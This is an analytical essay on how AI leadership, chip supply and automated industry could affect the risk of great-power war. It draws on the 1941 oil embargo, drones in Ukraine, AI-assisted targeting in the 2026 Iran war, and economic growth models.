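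Moving production abroad would reduce this leverage. In September 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, proposed that the United States make half of the chips it needs. He argued that the country could not defend Taiwan if it relied on Taiwan for the chips needed to fight. Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, said the island would not agree to a fifty-fifty split. Many Taiwanese fear that once Americans can get their chips from Arizona, they will care less about what happens to Taiwan.

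That fear is reasonable, but the United States has other interests in Taiwan besides chips. When it sent two carrier groups towards the island in 1996, TSMC was nine years old and far from indispensable. The United States also wants to keep its alliances with Japan and the Philippines, and both countries would be harder to defend if China held Taiwan. If the United States no longer needed Taiwan's chips, its resolve to defend the island would probably weaken but not disappear.

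Relocation also affects China's incentive to wait. If China expects American support for Taiwan to fade as new factories open, it has reason to be patient. If it mainly values the ability to disrupt Western AI, it has reason to act sooner, because that ability will shrink every year. The first consideration is probably stronger, since Chinese leaders wanted Taiwan long before it made chips. According to the Chinese account of the Beijing summit in May 2026, Xi told Trump that Taiwan was the most important issue between their countries and that mishandling it could "push the entire China-US relationship into a very dangerous situation".

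### The oil embargo of 1941

Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor is the usual warning against cutting a rival off from a vital import. Japan produced less than a tenth of the oil it used and bought about four-fifths from the United States. From July 1940, Washington restricted exports of aviation fuel and scrap metal in response to Japan's war in China and its advance into French Indochina. When Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina in July 1941, President Franklin Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States. Historians disagree about whether he meant to stop all oil sales, but officials under Dean Acheson at the State Department never released the frozen funds to pay for any. Britain and the Dutch government in exile imposed their own restrictions.

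At the end of July Admiral Osami Nagano, chief of the Navy General Staff, told the emperor that Japan's oil would last two years, or 18 months if there was a war. On 3 September he told a meeting of military and civilian leaders that "we are getting weaker" while the enemy grew stronger. Three days later, at a conference before the emperor, the head of the Planning Board warned that fuel stocks would run out by the following summer even with strict civilian rationing. The conference resolved to finish preparing for war by late October and to fight if diplomacy failed. Talks continued until late November, when the United States insisted that Japan withdraw from China and Indochina. Japan had about 43 million barrels of oil left when it attacked on 7 December, and its forces later seized the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies.

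Dale Copeland, who explains the First World War by Germany's fear of decline, argues in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) that expectations about trade can also lead to war. Liberals usually argue that trade prevents war because both sides would lose if trade stopped. Realists answer that a state which depends on imports will be tempted to seize their source. Copeland holds that either can be right, because dependence makes a state peaceful if it expects trade to continue but dangerous if it expects others to cut it off, even while goods are still flowing.

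A simple calculation captures the idea. Let open trade be worth B to a state, let losing it cost C, and let q be the chance that it stays open. The expected value of relying on trade is

**qB − (1 − q)C**

If the benefit of trade (B) is 10 and the cost of losing it (C) is 20, a state that is 90 per cent confident of future trade values it at 9 − 2 = 7. If its confidence falls to 50 per cent, the value is 5 − 10 = −5, even though the current volume of trade has not changed. The state then has a reason to look for an alternative, which may be conquest. If it can make a substitute at home, so that losing trade costs only 4, the value at 50 per cent is 5 − 2 = 3, and it can tolerate the uncertainty.

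Copeland's critics can object that Japan brought the embargo on itself by invading its neighbours, so its aggression explains the loss of trade at least as well as the reverse. Copeland thinks the causes run both ways, in a spiral where each side's precautions lead the other to take stronger ones. He also argues that Roosevelt increased the economic pressure on Japan, which helped lead to war, partly to keep Japan from joining Germany's attack on the Soviet Union.

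Under Copeland's theory, the unpredictability of the current dispute is itself dangerous. The United States stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025 and was licensing them again by August, and the present truce lasts two months at a time. China has little reason to count on American chips five years from now, and American manufacturers have little reason to count on Chinese rare earths. Both countries therefore fit the theory's description of a dependent state that is losing confidence.

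### Why chips are not oil

Japan in 1941 faced a date after which it could not fight at all, because its ships burned oil and the embargo had cut off its supply. Chips can work for years after an embargo begins, and most weapons use older kinds, which China makes in large quantities, so China's navy could keep operating without another H200. China faces only a slower relative decline in AI, which gives it less reason to hurry than Japan had. The comparison would be closer if AI progressed so fast that a two-year chip shortage left a country permanently behind, but even then China could still defend itself.

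China also has substitutes that Japan lacked. It makes fewer and slower AI chips, but it can increase output, and Chinese companies have found ways around the controls. In November 2026 reports emerged that Northwestern Polytechnical University, a Chinese military research centre, had obtained several H200s. A Foreign Ministry spokeswoman said she was not aware of the case, according to Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026). In the formula, C is much lower for China than it was for Japan, and Beijing's investment is lowering it further.

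Conquering Taiwan would not solve China's problem either. Japan could repair the oilfields it seized and pump oil again, but Taiwan's chip plants would probably stop for good. The only AI-related gain from an attack would be to deprive the West of chips, and China would lose a large part of its own economy. A Chinese government convinced that it was about to lose the AI race permanently might accept that loss. But since 2022 China has built factories, restricted metal exports and negotiated, and nothing in its behaviour suggests that it thinks the controls are about to make it lose for good.

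The last difference is that China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, so a war between them could destroy both countries. In 1941 Japan's leaders hoped to win quickly and then negotiate, and the worst they expected was a conventional defeat. But nuclear deterrence protects Taiwan less than it protects either homeland, because Taiwan has no nuclear weapons and the United States has no treaty obligation to defend it. Chinese leaders might persuade themselves that the United States would not risk its own cities for the island, while American leaders might convince themselves that China would not dare to attack.

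## AI in the wars in Ukraine and Iran

Whether rivals fear a broad lead depends partly on what it would let a state do in a conventional war. The wars in Ukraine and Iran offer the best evidence so far. Ukraine has used cheap drones to hold off Russia, a much larger country. In Iran, the United States and Israel controlled the air and had AI to help choose targets, but they had not won by late November 2026.

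### Why cheap drones helped Ukraine

| Drones made | Ukraine | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about 800,000 | about 140,000 |
| 2024 | about 2 million | more than 1.5 million |
| Latest yearly rate | about 4 million | about 2 million |

The figures for 2023 and 2024 come from Ukrainian officials and from Russia's president, Vladimir Putin. The latest Ukrainian figure comes from *Losing the War of the Future*, by the defence analyst Paul Scharre (Foreign Affairs, 2026). The latest Russian figure is what Ukrainian intelligence said Russia planned to make in 2025. It covers only small attack drones and excludes the tens of thousands of long-range drones that Russia has built to Iranian designs. Both governments have reason to exaggerate. Even so, the scale is far beyond anything in the West, where the US Army is acquiring only 50,000 drones.

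Foreign Affairs (2025) reports that by August 2025 Ukrainian drones accounted for 80 per cent of Russian casualties and 90 per cent of destroyed Russian tanks and armoured vehicles. Scharre writes only that drones cause most Russian casualties, which is a safer claim because nobody can reliably sort battlefield deaths by weapon. Neither figure measures the effect of AI, because human pilots still steer most of these drones by remote control.

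Drones are valuable to Ukraine largely because they are cheap, and Ukraine's economy is about a tenth the size of Russia's. A drone that costs a few hundred dollars can disable a tank that costs millions. Small drones use parts from the hobby market, which the Chinese company DJI dominates, so a poor country can buy much the same technology as a rich one. Drones also keep constant watch over the front, which makes it hard for either army to gather its forces for an attack. This hurts the attacker more, because it has to concentrate troops and cross open ground. At sea, Ukraine has almost no navy, but it has sunk 13 ships of Russia's Black Sea Fleet with anti-ship missiles and drone boats, which cost about $300,000 each.

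Conditions in Ukraine favour these weapons, however. Justin Bronk, an air power specialist, argues in Foreign Affairs that small drones have worked so well there because neither side controls the air. Both armies also lost much of their armour and many of their best units early in the war, and since mid-2023 they have mostly sent small groups of infantry against fixed lines. A fresh army with air cover might lose less to drones. Drones have helped Ukraine avoid defeat, but it has also depended on Western money, weapons and intelligence. Drones have not given it a way to win, because Russian drones have caused heavy losses in its own attacks.

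If cheap weapons make territory easier to defend, a state that fears falling behind has somewhat less reason to worry, because a rival's economic growth does less to reduce the state's chance of winning a later war.

### What onboard autonomy adds

A remotely piloted drone is most vulnerable just before it hits, because jamming is often strongest near the target and the radio link weakens as the drone descends. Many Ukrainian drones now have terminal guidance. The pilot selects a target on the screen, and software follows its image and steers the drone for the last few hundred metres, even if the link fails. Ukraine also makes drones with a range of up to 600 miles that navigate without satellite signals by comparing camera images with stored satellite pictures.

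Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, estimated in 2025 that autonomous guidance could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army would get five times as many hits from the same number of drones. That would be a bigger gain than Ukraine has made by doubling drone production since 2024. But Ukraine would not keep this advantage for long, because the software is simple and Russia can copy it. Expensive missiles have used similar image-tracking since the 1970s. Both armies also avoid jamming without AI, by controlling drones through a fibre-optic cable that trails behind them.

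*The LLM Mirage* (2026) points out that weapons of this kind often rely on commercial parts and relatively simple models, and warns that rules based on the computing power used in training would miss them. Because such weapons often don't need frontier models, leading in frontier AI is less likely to mean leading on the battlefield, and a country with the world's best language model could still have too few drones.

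### From sensor to target

The United States and Israel began their war on Iran on 28 February 2026. They struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with help from the Maven Smart System, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, Newsweek, 2026). They also killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

Maven is a command system that the American company Palantir supplies to the US armed forces. It collects satellite images, surveillance data and intelligence reports, uses AI to pick out objects and places that may matter, and shows officers the results on a single interface. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that Maven also helps officers identify the most important targets and choose weapons for attacking them. Officers still decide whether to strike, but Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*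 reports that Maven cuts planning time from hours or days to minutes.

Maven included Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, but accounts differ on what Claude did. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. A New York Times article in Oman Observer says that Claude works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers and does not directly create targets. The accounts may differ partly in wording, since a point of interest becomes a target once an officer approves it.

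AI accounts for only part of the pace of a thousand targets in a day, because the United States had spent years preparing. Semafor describes a target list that US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had compiled over decades. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* adds that officials had reportedly put hundreds of new locations on potential target lists in the weeks before the war. AI helps more with targets that are moving or unknown. Scharre describes American planners using it to set priorities and assemble strikes while aircraft were in the air and changing course.

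The attackers also controlled the sky. Israel and the United States had bombed Iran for 12 days in June 2025, and in the first 100 hours of the new war American aircraft essentially neutralized what was left of its air defences. In those 100 hours they hit nearly 2,000 targets with more than 2,000 munitions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*. That ratio of about one munition per target owes more to precision weapons than to AI.

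Ukraine is a rough comparison. In 2022, American officers used Maven to locate Russian equipment and passed the information to Ukraine. This helped Ukrainian gunners, but Ukraine could not bomb 1,000 targets in a day because it lacked the aircraft, munitions and control of the air. Targeting software makes an air force faster only if it can already reach its targets.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war in Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in the country's south. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Most of the dead were children. American estimates put the number of children killed at about 120, while Iranian state media put it at 168.

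American intelligence had listed the site as a military facility, which it once was. By 2018, commercial satellite images showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch. An American analyst recorded the change in 2019, but in a system that did not connect to the main military intelligence database. These details come from *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a report by China's state broadcaster, CCTV, which draws on American press coverage of an unpublished Pentagon inquiry.

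Accounts differ on how much AI was to blame. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Semafor's sources blamed humans. In September, Bloomberg reported that investigators had found excessive reliance on AI, as well as old images and staff cuts. It also reported that Maven had recommended the site. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it, and Outlook India quotes the company as saying there is no evidence that its software was at fault. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told an interviewer in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played.

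These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. The original mistake was probably relying on old intelligence, which an air force without AI could also have done. In 1999 a faulty American target file led to the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. But a fast AI system leaves less time to notice a bad entry, and staff check less carefully if they think the software is checking for them. In a war between great powers, a similar error could lead to a strike on a nuclear command post, and the government attacked might retaliate before learning that it was an accident.

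### What the bombing achieved

By the time a ceasefire stopped the first phase of the war on 8 April, the United States had carried out more than 13,000 strikes in 39 days. Iran had launched more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region. The attacks killed seven American service members and destroyed or damaged at least eight aircraft. Iran also stopped most traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route for much of the world's oil.

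In June the United States and Iran signed a preliminary deal. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) reports that Iran was to dilute its highly enriched uranium, while the United States waived sanctions and let Iran sell oil freely. Turse (2026), in *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump's Failed Iran War Objectives*, found that President Trump had achieved none of his stated goals by June, and Shuker and Milburn (2026), in *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed*, even described Iran as dictating the terms of the peace. The deal expired in August without a lasting settlement, and in late November Iran was still attacking American forces and tankers.

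Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told Newsweek that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". That seems right, because Maven could help a commander destroy more launchers in a day but could not make Iran's government accept American terms. As in Fearon's auction, the side that cared more held out against a stronger one, although Iran had no nuclear weapons. Iran's leaders were fighting for their regime, while the United States was unwilling to invade and was suffering from the disruption to oil.

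The Iran war was arguably a test of bombing more than of AI. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, considers it another failure of strategic air power, which has long disappointed people who expected it to win wars alone. An automated army that could occupy territory without many casualties might have achieved more. Iran also suffered terribly, and other governments may remember the killing of its leader more than the terms of the June deal. The war therefore shows that fast targeting is not enough for victory, but it does not show that a broad lead would be harmless.

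It also points to a danger that accounts of preventive war tend to miss, because the stronger side attacked. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* warns that AI may make war more likely. A leading state that believes faster targeting will bring a quick victory may start a war it would otherwise have avoided, even if that belief is wrong.

The cost of defending against cheap weapons also limited the American advantage. A Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million and a Shahed, the Iranian attack drone, about $35,000, so shooting down a Shahed with a Patriot cost the defender more than 100 times what the drone cost the attacker. Scharre estimates that the United States used about half its Patriot missiles and between 50 and 80 per cent of its THAAD interceptors, which stop ballistic missiles. Replacing them will take years, and in the meantime American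 forces in Asia are less well protected. Cheaper interceptors such as the Merops, at about $15,000 each, could make defence less expensive than attack, but only if factories can make enough of them.

### What other governments may learn

North Korea's government had concluded long before this war that giving up a nuclear programme leaves a country open to attack. In 2011, while NATO was bombing Libya, its foreign ministry described Libya's earlier agreement to give up its nuclear programme as a way of disarming the country before attacking it. In 2016 its state news agency said much the same about Iraq. Putin said in 2017 that North Koreans would rather "eat grass" than abandon their programme, because they remembered what had happened to Saddam Hussein. North Korea has also made AI a military priority. In March 2025, after North Korean troops had fought for Russia against Ukraine, Kim Jong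 Un said that unmanned weapons and AI should have top priority in modernizing the armed forces.

China's armed forces were interested in military AI before the war in Iran. The country's 2019 defence white paper predicted that "intelligent warfare" was on the horizon. CCTV's report on Minab emphasized old imagery and excessive trust in Maven, but it is weak evidence of what Chinese officers learned from the campaign, because a state broadcaster has reason to publicize American mistakes whatever the officers think. Chinese planners can take comfort that a weaker country survived the war, or worry that American forces killed its leader on the first day.

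Governments without nuclear weapons now have a stronger argument for acquiring them. Iran had enriched uranium close to weapons grade without building a bomb, and suffered two bombing campaigns in nine months. The attacks have also made its programme harder to monitor. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium when the first campaign began in June 2025, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the agency cannot establish where the material is now. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) adds that inspectors do not know the exact location of an enrichment plant that Iran declared at Isfahan. Iran's government says it cannot discuss monitoring while under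 military threat, according to AP's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

Such a government also has good reasons not to build nuclear weapons. Its enemies may attack before the bomb is ready, and fear of an Iranian bomb was one of the reasons for attacking Iran. Better surveillance could make a secret programme easier to find. Iran's resistance also suggests that missiles, drones and the ability to close a vital sea route such as the Strait of Hormuz can deter an enemy to some extent, although they did not prevent the attack. But many countries have no such route to close, and those facing a much stronger enemy without a reliable ally will probably find nuclear weapons more attractive than before.

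A broad AI lead could cause nuclear proliferation even if the other great powers accepted it. A state trying to build a nuclear weapon is approaching the kind of threshold that Levy considers most likely to provoke a preventive attack. The leader's conventional strength would give weaker states a reason to cross that threshold and make the leader more confident that it could stop them.

### Quantity and concealment

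In a RAND report, Burdette and colleagues (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, ask how AI might change war more generally. They examine quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralized against decentralized command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. On the first, they use a model of attrition from the First World War, Lanchester's square law:

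**fighting strength = effectiveness of each unit × (number of units)²**

An extra aircraft adds to its side's fire and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets, so a force's strength grows with the square of its numbers. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won* describes an example from the report, in which 300 elite autonomous fighters meet 950 cheap ones. If each elite fighter is nine times as effective, the elite force has a strength of 9 × 300² = 810,000. The cheap force has a strength of 950² = 902,500 and wins with about 300 aircraft left. The report takes the ratio of nine from the advantage of Germany's first jet fighter over the American P-51 in 1945, and suggests that one advanced power is unlikely to achieve a much larger advantage in quality over another.

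AI makes combat aircraft cheaper by removing the pilot. A robotic aircraft needs no cockpit or life support, and an air force can store it for years like a missile. The report estimates that China's J-20, a crewed stealth fighter, costs 4.7 times as much as one such aircraft would. If elite aircraft cost as much as a J-20, the 950 robotic aircraft would cost about two-thirds as much as the 300 elite aircraft they defeated.

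The cheap aircraft's victory depends heavily on the assumption that every aircraft can join the fight at once. If they could attack only one at a time, each elite fighter would shoot down nine before being lost, and the elite force would win with almost 200 fighters left. Long-range missiles or a strike on the airfields could produce that kind of fight.

Cheap drones may help weaker states, as in Ukraine, but they favour whichever country has the most factories. Suppose two great powers have equally good drones and one has three times as many. Under the square law, the larger force would destroy the smaller while losing about 6 per cent of its drones. With twice as many, it would lose about 13 per cent. Large numbers of cheap weapons protect a weaker country against a rival with a few advanced, expensive ones, but not against a rival that can make far more cheap weapons. China, which already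 dominates the civilian drone market, is currently best placed to do that.

Burdette and colleagues expect AI to help both those hiding forces and those trying to find them. They discuss "fog of war machines", an idea described in War on the Rocks in 2019, which are AI systems that plan deception, for example by coordinating decoys, generating false radio traffic and moving real forces when no satellite is overhead. Combining reports from many sensors is a hard computational problem, and no AI can analyse information it does not have. These limits reduce certainty more than usefulness, since an approximate answer may be good enough to aim a bomb. But Iran's experience suggests that the hider has the advantage, since it kept launching missiles and drones through 39 days of bombing by opponents with far better sensors and control of its skies.

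According to the report, command will probably change less dramatically, because local units will still know things that headquarters does not. In cyberspace, AI might eventually favour the defence by helping programmers write code with fewer flaws, although an attacker could target the defender's AI.

### What a decisive lead would take

Against a great power, the leader would first have to produce several times as many drones, munitions and replacements as its rival. A self-expanding robot industry might make that possible, but better targeting software would not. The leader would then have to break through air defences much stronger than Iran's, and find mobile forces faster than the rival could move them or confuse the leader's sensors. It would also need enough interceptors to protect its own bases during these attacks.

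All of this would have to happen before the rival caught up. Scharre reports that Chinese AI models trail American ones by only a few months, and he expects other armed forces to have tools like Maven soon. He may overstate how equal this makes the two sides, since he also argues that a country's AI power will depend on its total computing capacity, which is harder to match because a rival can copy a model but not computing capacity. But armed forces absorb new technology slowly, and a lead of a few months in software is of little use to an army that needs years to reorganize around it. The Carnegie Endowment doubts that the US military can transform itself with AI in the near future, and Scharre told 80,000 Hours that swarms of cooperating drones would probably reshape warfare over several decades. The precision weapons that alarmed Marshal Ogarkov were also slow to mature.

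Scharre recommends stretching a three-month lead to 18 months, which he thinks would give the United States a small edge in a constant race. A rival could probably tolerate that edge. It would have more to fear if the leader's factories, chips and military organization all improved faster than the rival could copy them, because the gap would then grow every year the rival waited.

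## A country that outgrows the rest of the world

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson describes how the gap between a leader in AI and everyone else could keep growing. Davidson is a researcher at Forethought, an institute that studies how advanced AI may change society. He thinks a leading country might eventually produce more than 99 per cent of world output without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. He calls the argument speculative and deliberately leaves out whether other countries would use force to stop the leader. But a rival convinced by it would have good reason to consider using force early.

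### How a lead widens

In recent history, national economies have doubled roughly every 30 years. If the American economy is eight times the size of the British one and both grow at the same percentage rate, it stays eight times as large. A country can use its output to build more machines but cannot directly use it to produce more workers, and machines are of little use without workers.

Davidson expects AGI to remove this limit. He means AI that automates physical labour as well as cognitive work. A country could then spend its output on chips and robots, which would produce more output, which would pay for more chips and robots. Davidson expects growth to become superexponential as a result, meaning that the percentage rate of growth itself rises. He illustrates this with the equation

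**Y(t) = Y0/(1 − kY0t)**

where Y0 is a country's output at the start, Y(t) is its output after t years, and k is a constant. In this equation an economy's percentage growth rate at any moment is k times its output, so a larger economy grows faster than a smaller one. Suppose k is 0.001, and two economies that do not trade with each other start at 30 and 20.

| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio | Leader's growth rate | Follower's growth rate |
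|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 20 | 1.5 | 3% | 2% |
| 20 | 75 | 33.3 | 2.25 | 7.5% | 3.3% |
| 30 | 300 | 50 | 6 | 30% | 5% |

The gap widens mostly in the last ten years. In the equation, the leader's output becomes infinite soon after year 33, so the equation can only describe the period before an economy runs into physical limits.

In the bargaining model, a shift this gradual need not lead to war. Suppose the follower's chance of winning a war equals its share of the two countries' combined output, which falls from 40 per cent to 14 per cent over the 30 years. With δ at 0.9 a year and war costs of 1, the left side of the inequality never rises much above 0.05. That is well below even the lower threshold for war, 0.11, which applies when the rising state bargains hard. If k is ten times as large, the same change takes three years. The left side then reaches 0.18 at the start of the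 third year, and the follower would fight a rival that bargains hard but not one that bargains generously.

Davidson's equation also exaggerates how much a larger economy gains from its size. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) derives superexponential growth from standard economic models. If AI can replace workers, doubling the machines and the AI workforce roughly doubles output, and the extra research also raises productivity. The yearly increase in output is then proportional to Y^c, where Y is output and c is greater than 1. Davidson's equation in effect sets c at 2. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate of 0.32 for the contribution of research, which puts c at about 1.32 at most. With that value, and the leader again starting with growth of 3 per cent a year, the two economies reach about 87 and 50 after 30 years. The ratio between them rises from 1.5 to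 1.7, compared with 6 under Davidson's equation.

### More than half of world output

Davidson considers four objections to his own argument. The first is that countries that trade with one another grow as a bloc, so a leader needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest of the world. If another economy of 20 joined the follower, the two would start at 40 and reach 200 after 20 years, against the leader's 75. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the other countries could outgrow it by trading among themselves.

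Davidson thinks the United States could come to produce more than the rest of the world combined. He estimates that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and says a similar rise would take the American share to about 70 per cent. (The American share is already a quarter, so it can't rise eightfold, but American output is a third of everyone else's, and multiplying that ratio by eight gives a share of 73 per cent.) The comparison is generous, because by Angus Maddison's estimates Britain produced about 1 per cent of world output in 1500, 3 per cent in 1700 and 9 per cent in 1870, so an eightfold rise took more than three centuries. Counting from 1700, the rise was about threefold, which would give the United States roughly half of world output. Britain itself never came close to outproducing the rest of the world.

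An alliance could reach the threshold more easily, since the United States and its allies already produce over half of world output. The US government has begun to organize some of them. *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of the 2026 *Economic Report of the President*, describes Pax Silica, an American partnership on AI supply chains with members as varied as Japan and Qatar.

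Davidson next considers the objection that no country can make everything it needs. A country that stopped trading would have to rediscover, for example, what the Dutch company ASML knows about making chips. He imagines output everywhere falling to a third for a time, which would leave the leader's share unchanged. He thinks a government might accept this if its economy was growing fast enough to recover soon, or might cut its ties gradually. But the losses would probably be unequal, because a country that cut itself off would lose all its foreign suppliers, while the others could still trade with one another.

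Davidson finds technological diffusion the most convincing objection, because followers can copy what the leader has to discover. If copying let the smaller economy in the example grow at the leader's percentage rate, the two economies would reach 300 and 200 after 30 years, and the ratio would still be 1.5. American companies would also want to sell their AI abroad, because most of the world's workers and factories are there. Davidson gives the example of American AI systems showing German workers how to build advanced robots in German factories, which leaves the robots and the next generation of factories in Germany.

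Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. Its government would have to forbid many profitable sales and make its own people poorer for a time. He thinks this is most likely if the United States and its allies extend their export controls on chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. It could also happen if a small group seized power and used obedient AI systems to control the economy.

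Britain's experience suggests that such an effort might fail. Erdil and Besiroglu recount that it banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during its industrial rise. From the 1780s to the 1840s, smugglers carried out machines and blueprints anyway, and many of the workers left. Britain repealed the bans in the 1840s. The White House wants supremacy through "technology exports" rather than a complete ban, which would spread AI to most countries while denying some of it to China. That is a poor way to outgrow the rest of the world, although the chapter's talk of "American AI dominance" would do little to reassure a Chinese reader.

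Davidson's last objection is that outgrowing the rest sets a precedent. If 51 of 100 equally rich people formed a bloc and outgrew the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25, so anyone invited to join the first bloc should worry about being left out of the second. This is another commitment problem, among allies, and it is most serious for the smaller members of an American bloc, because the United States would produce much of the bloc's output. Davidson's best answers are that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together and that a single country's government could stop its own regions from breaking away, but the second would not reassure an ally.

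Even a country that got far ahead would eventually reach the limits of technology, and others would catch up. Davidson suggests the leader could make its advantage permanent by claiming resources in space first. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever collected the rest would have a vastly larger economy. It is unclear whether a country with 60 per cent of world output could claim much more than 60 per cent of those resources, especially if other countries saw what it was doing.

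### Robots that build robots

Davidson and his colleague Rose Hadshar call the physical side of this growth the industrial explosion. In a 2025 essay, they expected it to begin with AI directing human workers, which might raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers, and robot factories would build more robot factories, with their number doubling about once a year with existing technology. Much later, tiny machines that assemble things atom by atom might double in number in days or weeks.

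Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reached a similar yearly figure from official statistics. By AGI he means AI that can do human work at a competitive cost, and he assumes no superintelligence and no new technology. He used the US government's 2017 tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as the electricity and ore that an aluminium smelter needs, and companion tables of each industry's buildings and equipment. Together, the tables show what an economy must produce to build a copy of itself. Binder replaced the workers with robots and chips in his calculation, then worked out the fastest rate at which the whole economy could grow. He found that output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time.

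The figure is so high because present-day economies consume about four-fifths of what they produce and spend most of the rest replacing worn-out equipment. More factories would be pointless without people to staff them, but robot workers would make them extremely profitable. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of workers paid $30 an hour earns back its price in 1,000 hours, or six weeks. Binder estimates that an automated economy reinvesting only half its output would still double every 20 months.

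The start would be slower, because today's factories make few robots and few of the machine tools needed to build them. In Binder's model, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. He thinks there are enough minerals, but that cheap oil would run out, and that an economy that avoided fossil fuels would take closer to two years to double.

Binder's tables show what an average mix of industries could achieve, but an early build-out might stall for lack of particular parts. For instance, most robot joints use motors with rare-earth magnets, which China could withhold. Epoch AI, a research group, points out that production would take time to catch up even if AI capabilities jumped overnight. A participant in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* gives the example of Waymo, which has driverless cars that basically work but will need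 years to replace most taxis.

### Where superintelligence comes in

Binder's calculation requires only broad automation, but it gives a much smaller lead than Davidson's. With no new technology, an automated economy grows very fast but at a steady rate, so the ratio between two such economies stays the same as they grow. Binder notes that if output doubles every year, a two-year head start gives a country four times its rival's production. That is far less than 99 per cent of world output, but it is still a broad lead. Under Lanchester's square law, a force with four times as many equally good drones would destroy the smaller one while losing about 3 per cent of its own.

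The ratio will keep rising only if the leader's technology keeps improving faster than its rival's. AI researchers no better than human ones might make that happen if there were enough of them, but a country that automated most of its research would be close to the intelligence recursion that Hendrycks and Khoja want to deter. Doubling times of weeks would require machines that nobody knows how to build, and inventing them soon would probably require superintelligence. In Davidson's most extreme case, a single company with $1 trillion of machinery overtakes the rest of the world's $400 trillion in nine months, which would require its machinery to double every month. He would bet against that happening immediately after AGI.

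However, a country might not stay at the intermediate stage for long. Binder expects AI minds to vastly outnumber human ones within a few doublings, and then to transform production with new technology. According to the White House chapter, AI that did all human tasks at computer speed would already be superintelligent. A rival might accept being outproduced four to one if it were sure the leader would go no further, but an automated economy would have the chips, electricity and AI workers to try to build superintelligence.

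### Turning factories into weapons

Binder argues that military power still depends on industrial capacity, and that an automated economy could outproduce its rivals in any weapon while needing few soldiers and no arms workers. China would start with more industrial capacity. The figures below are rounded and come from the International Federation of Robotics, the World Bank, the World Steel Association and national energy statistics.

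| 2024 | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots installed during the year | 34,000 | 295,000 |
| Industrial robots in use | 390,000 | 2 million |
| Manufacturing output (value added) | $2.9 trillion | $4.7 trillion |
| Electricity generated (terawatt-hours) | 4,400 | 10,000 |
| Generating capacity added (gigawatts) | 50 | 430 |
| Crude steel (million tonnes) | 80 | 1,000 |

If an automated economy doubles every year, a country with 1.6 times its rival's manufacturing can begin eight months later and still catch up. If annual robot installations are a better measure of the starting point, China could begin three years later. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states could lose the race to AGI and still win the race to industrial dominance. These figures make that plausible, at least for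 China.

The United States has more computing power, which robots also need. The White House puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity in May 2025 at about 74 per cent, although the data cover only 10 to 20 per cent of the world total. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that American companies will complete another 183 gigawatts of data centres by 2032. If they ran constantly, these data centres would use over a third as much electricity as the country generated in 2024. China added more than twice that many gigawatts of generating capacity in a single year, though much of it was solar and wind, which do not generate power constantly.

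Converting civilian factories to military production takes time. American carmakers stopped making civilian cars in February 1942. Ford had started building its Willow Run bomber plant almost a year earlier, but the plant did not produce its first complete bombers until autumn 1942 or reach one an hour until 1944. Total American aircraft production rose from about 19,000 in 1941 to 96,000 in 1944. More recently, the United States raised its output of 155-millimetre artillery shells from about 14,000 a month in early 2022 to about 40,000 in 2025, far short of its goal of 100,000. Shells need explosives and heavy forgings that ordinary factories cannot supply, but small drones are easier to produce, as Ukraine has shown.

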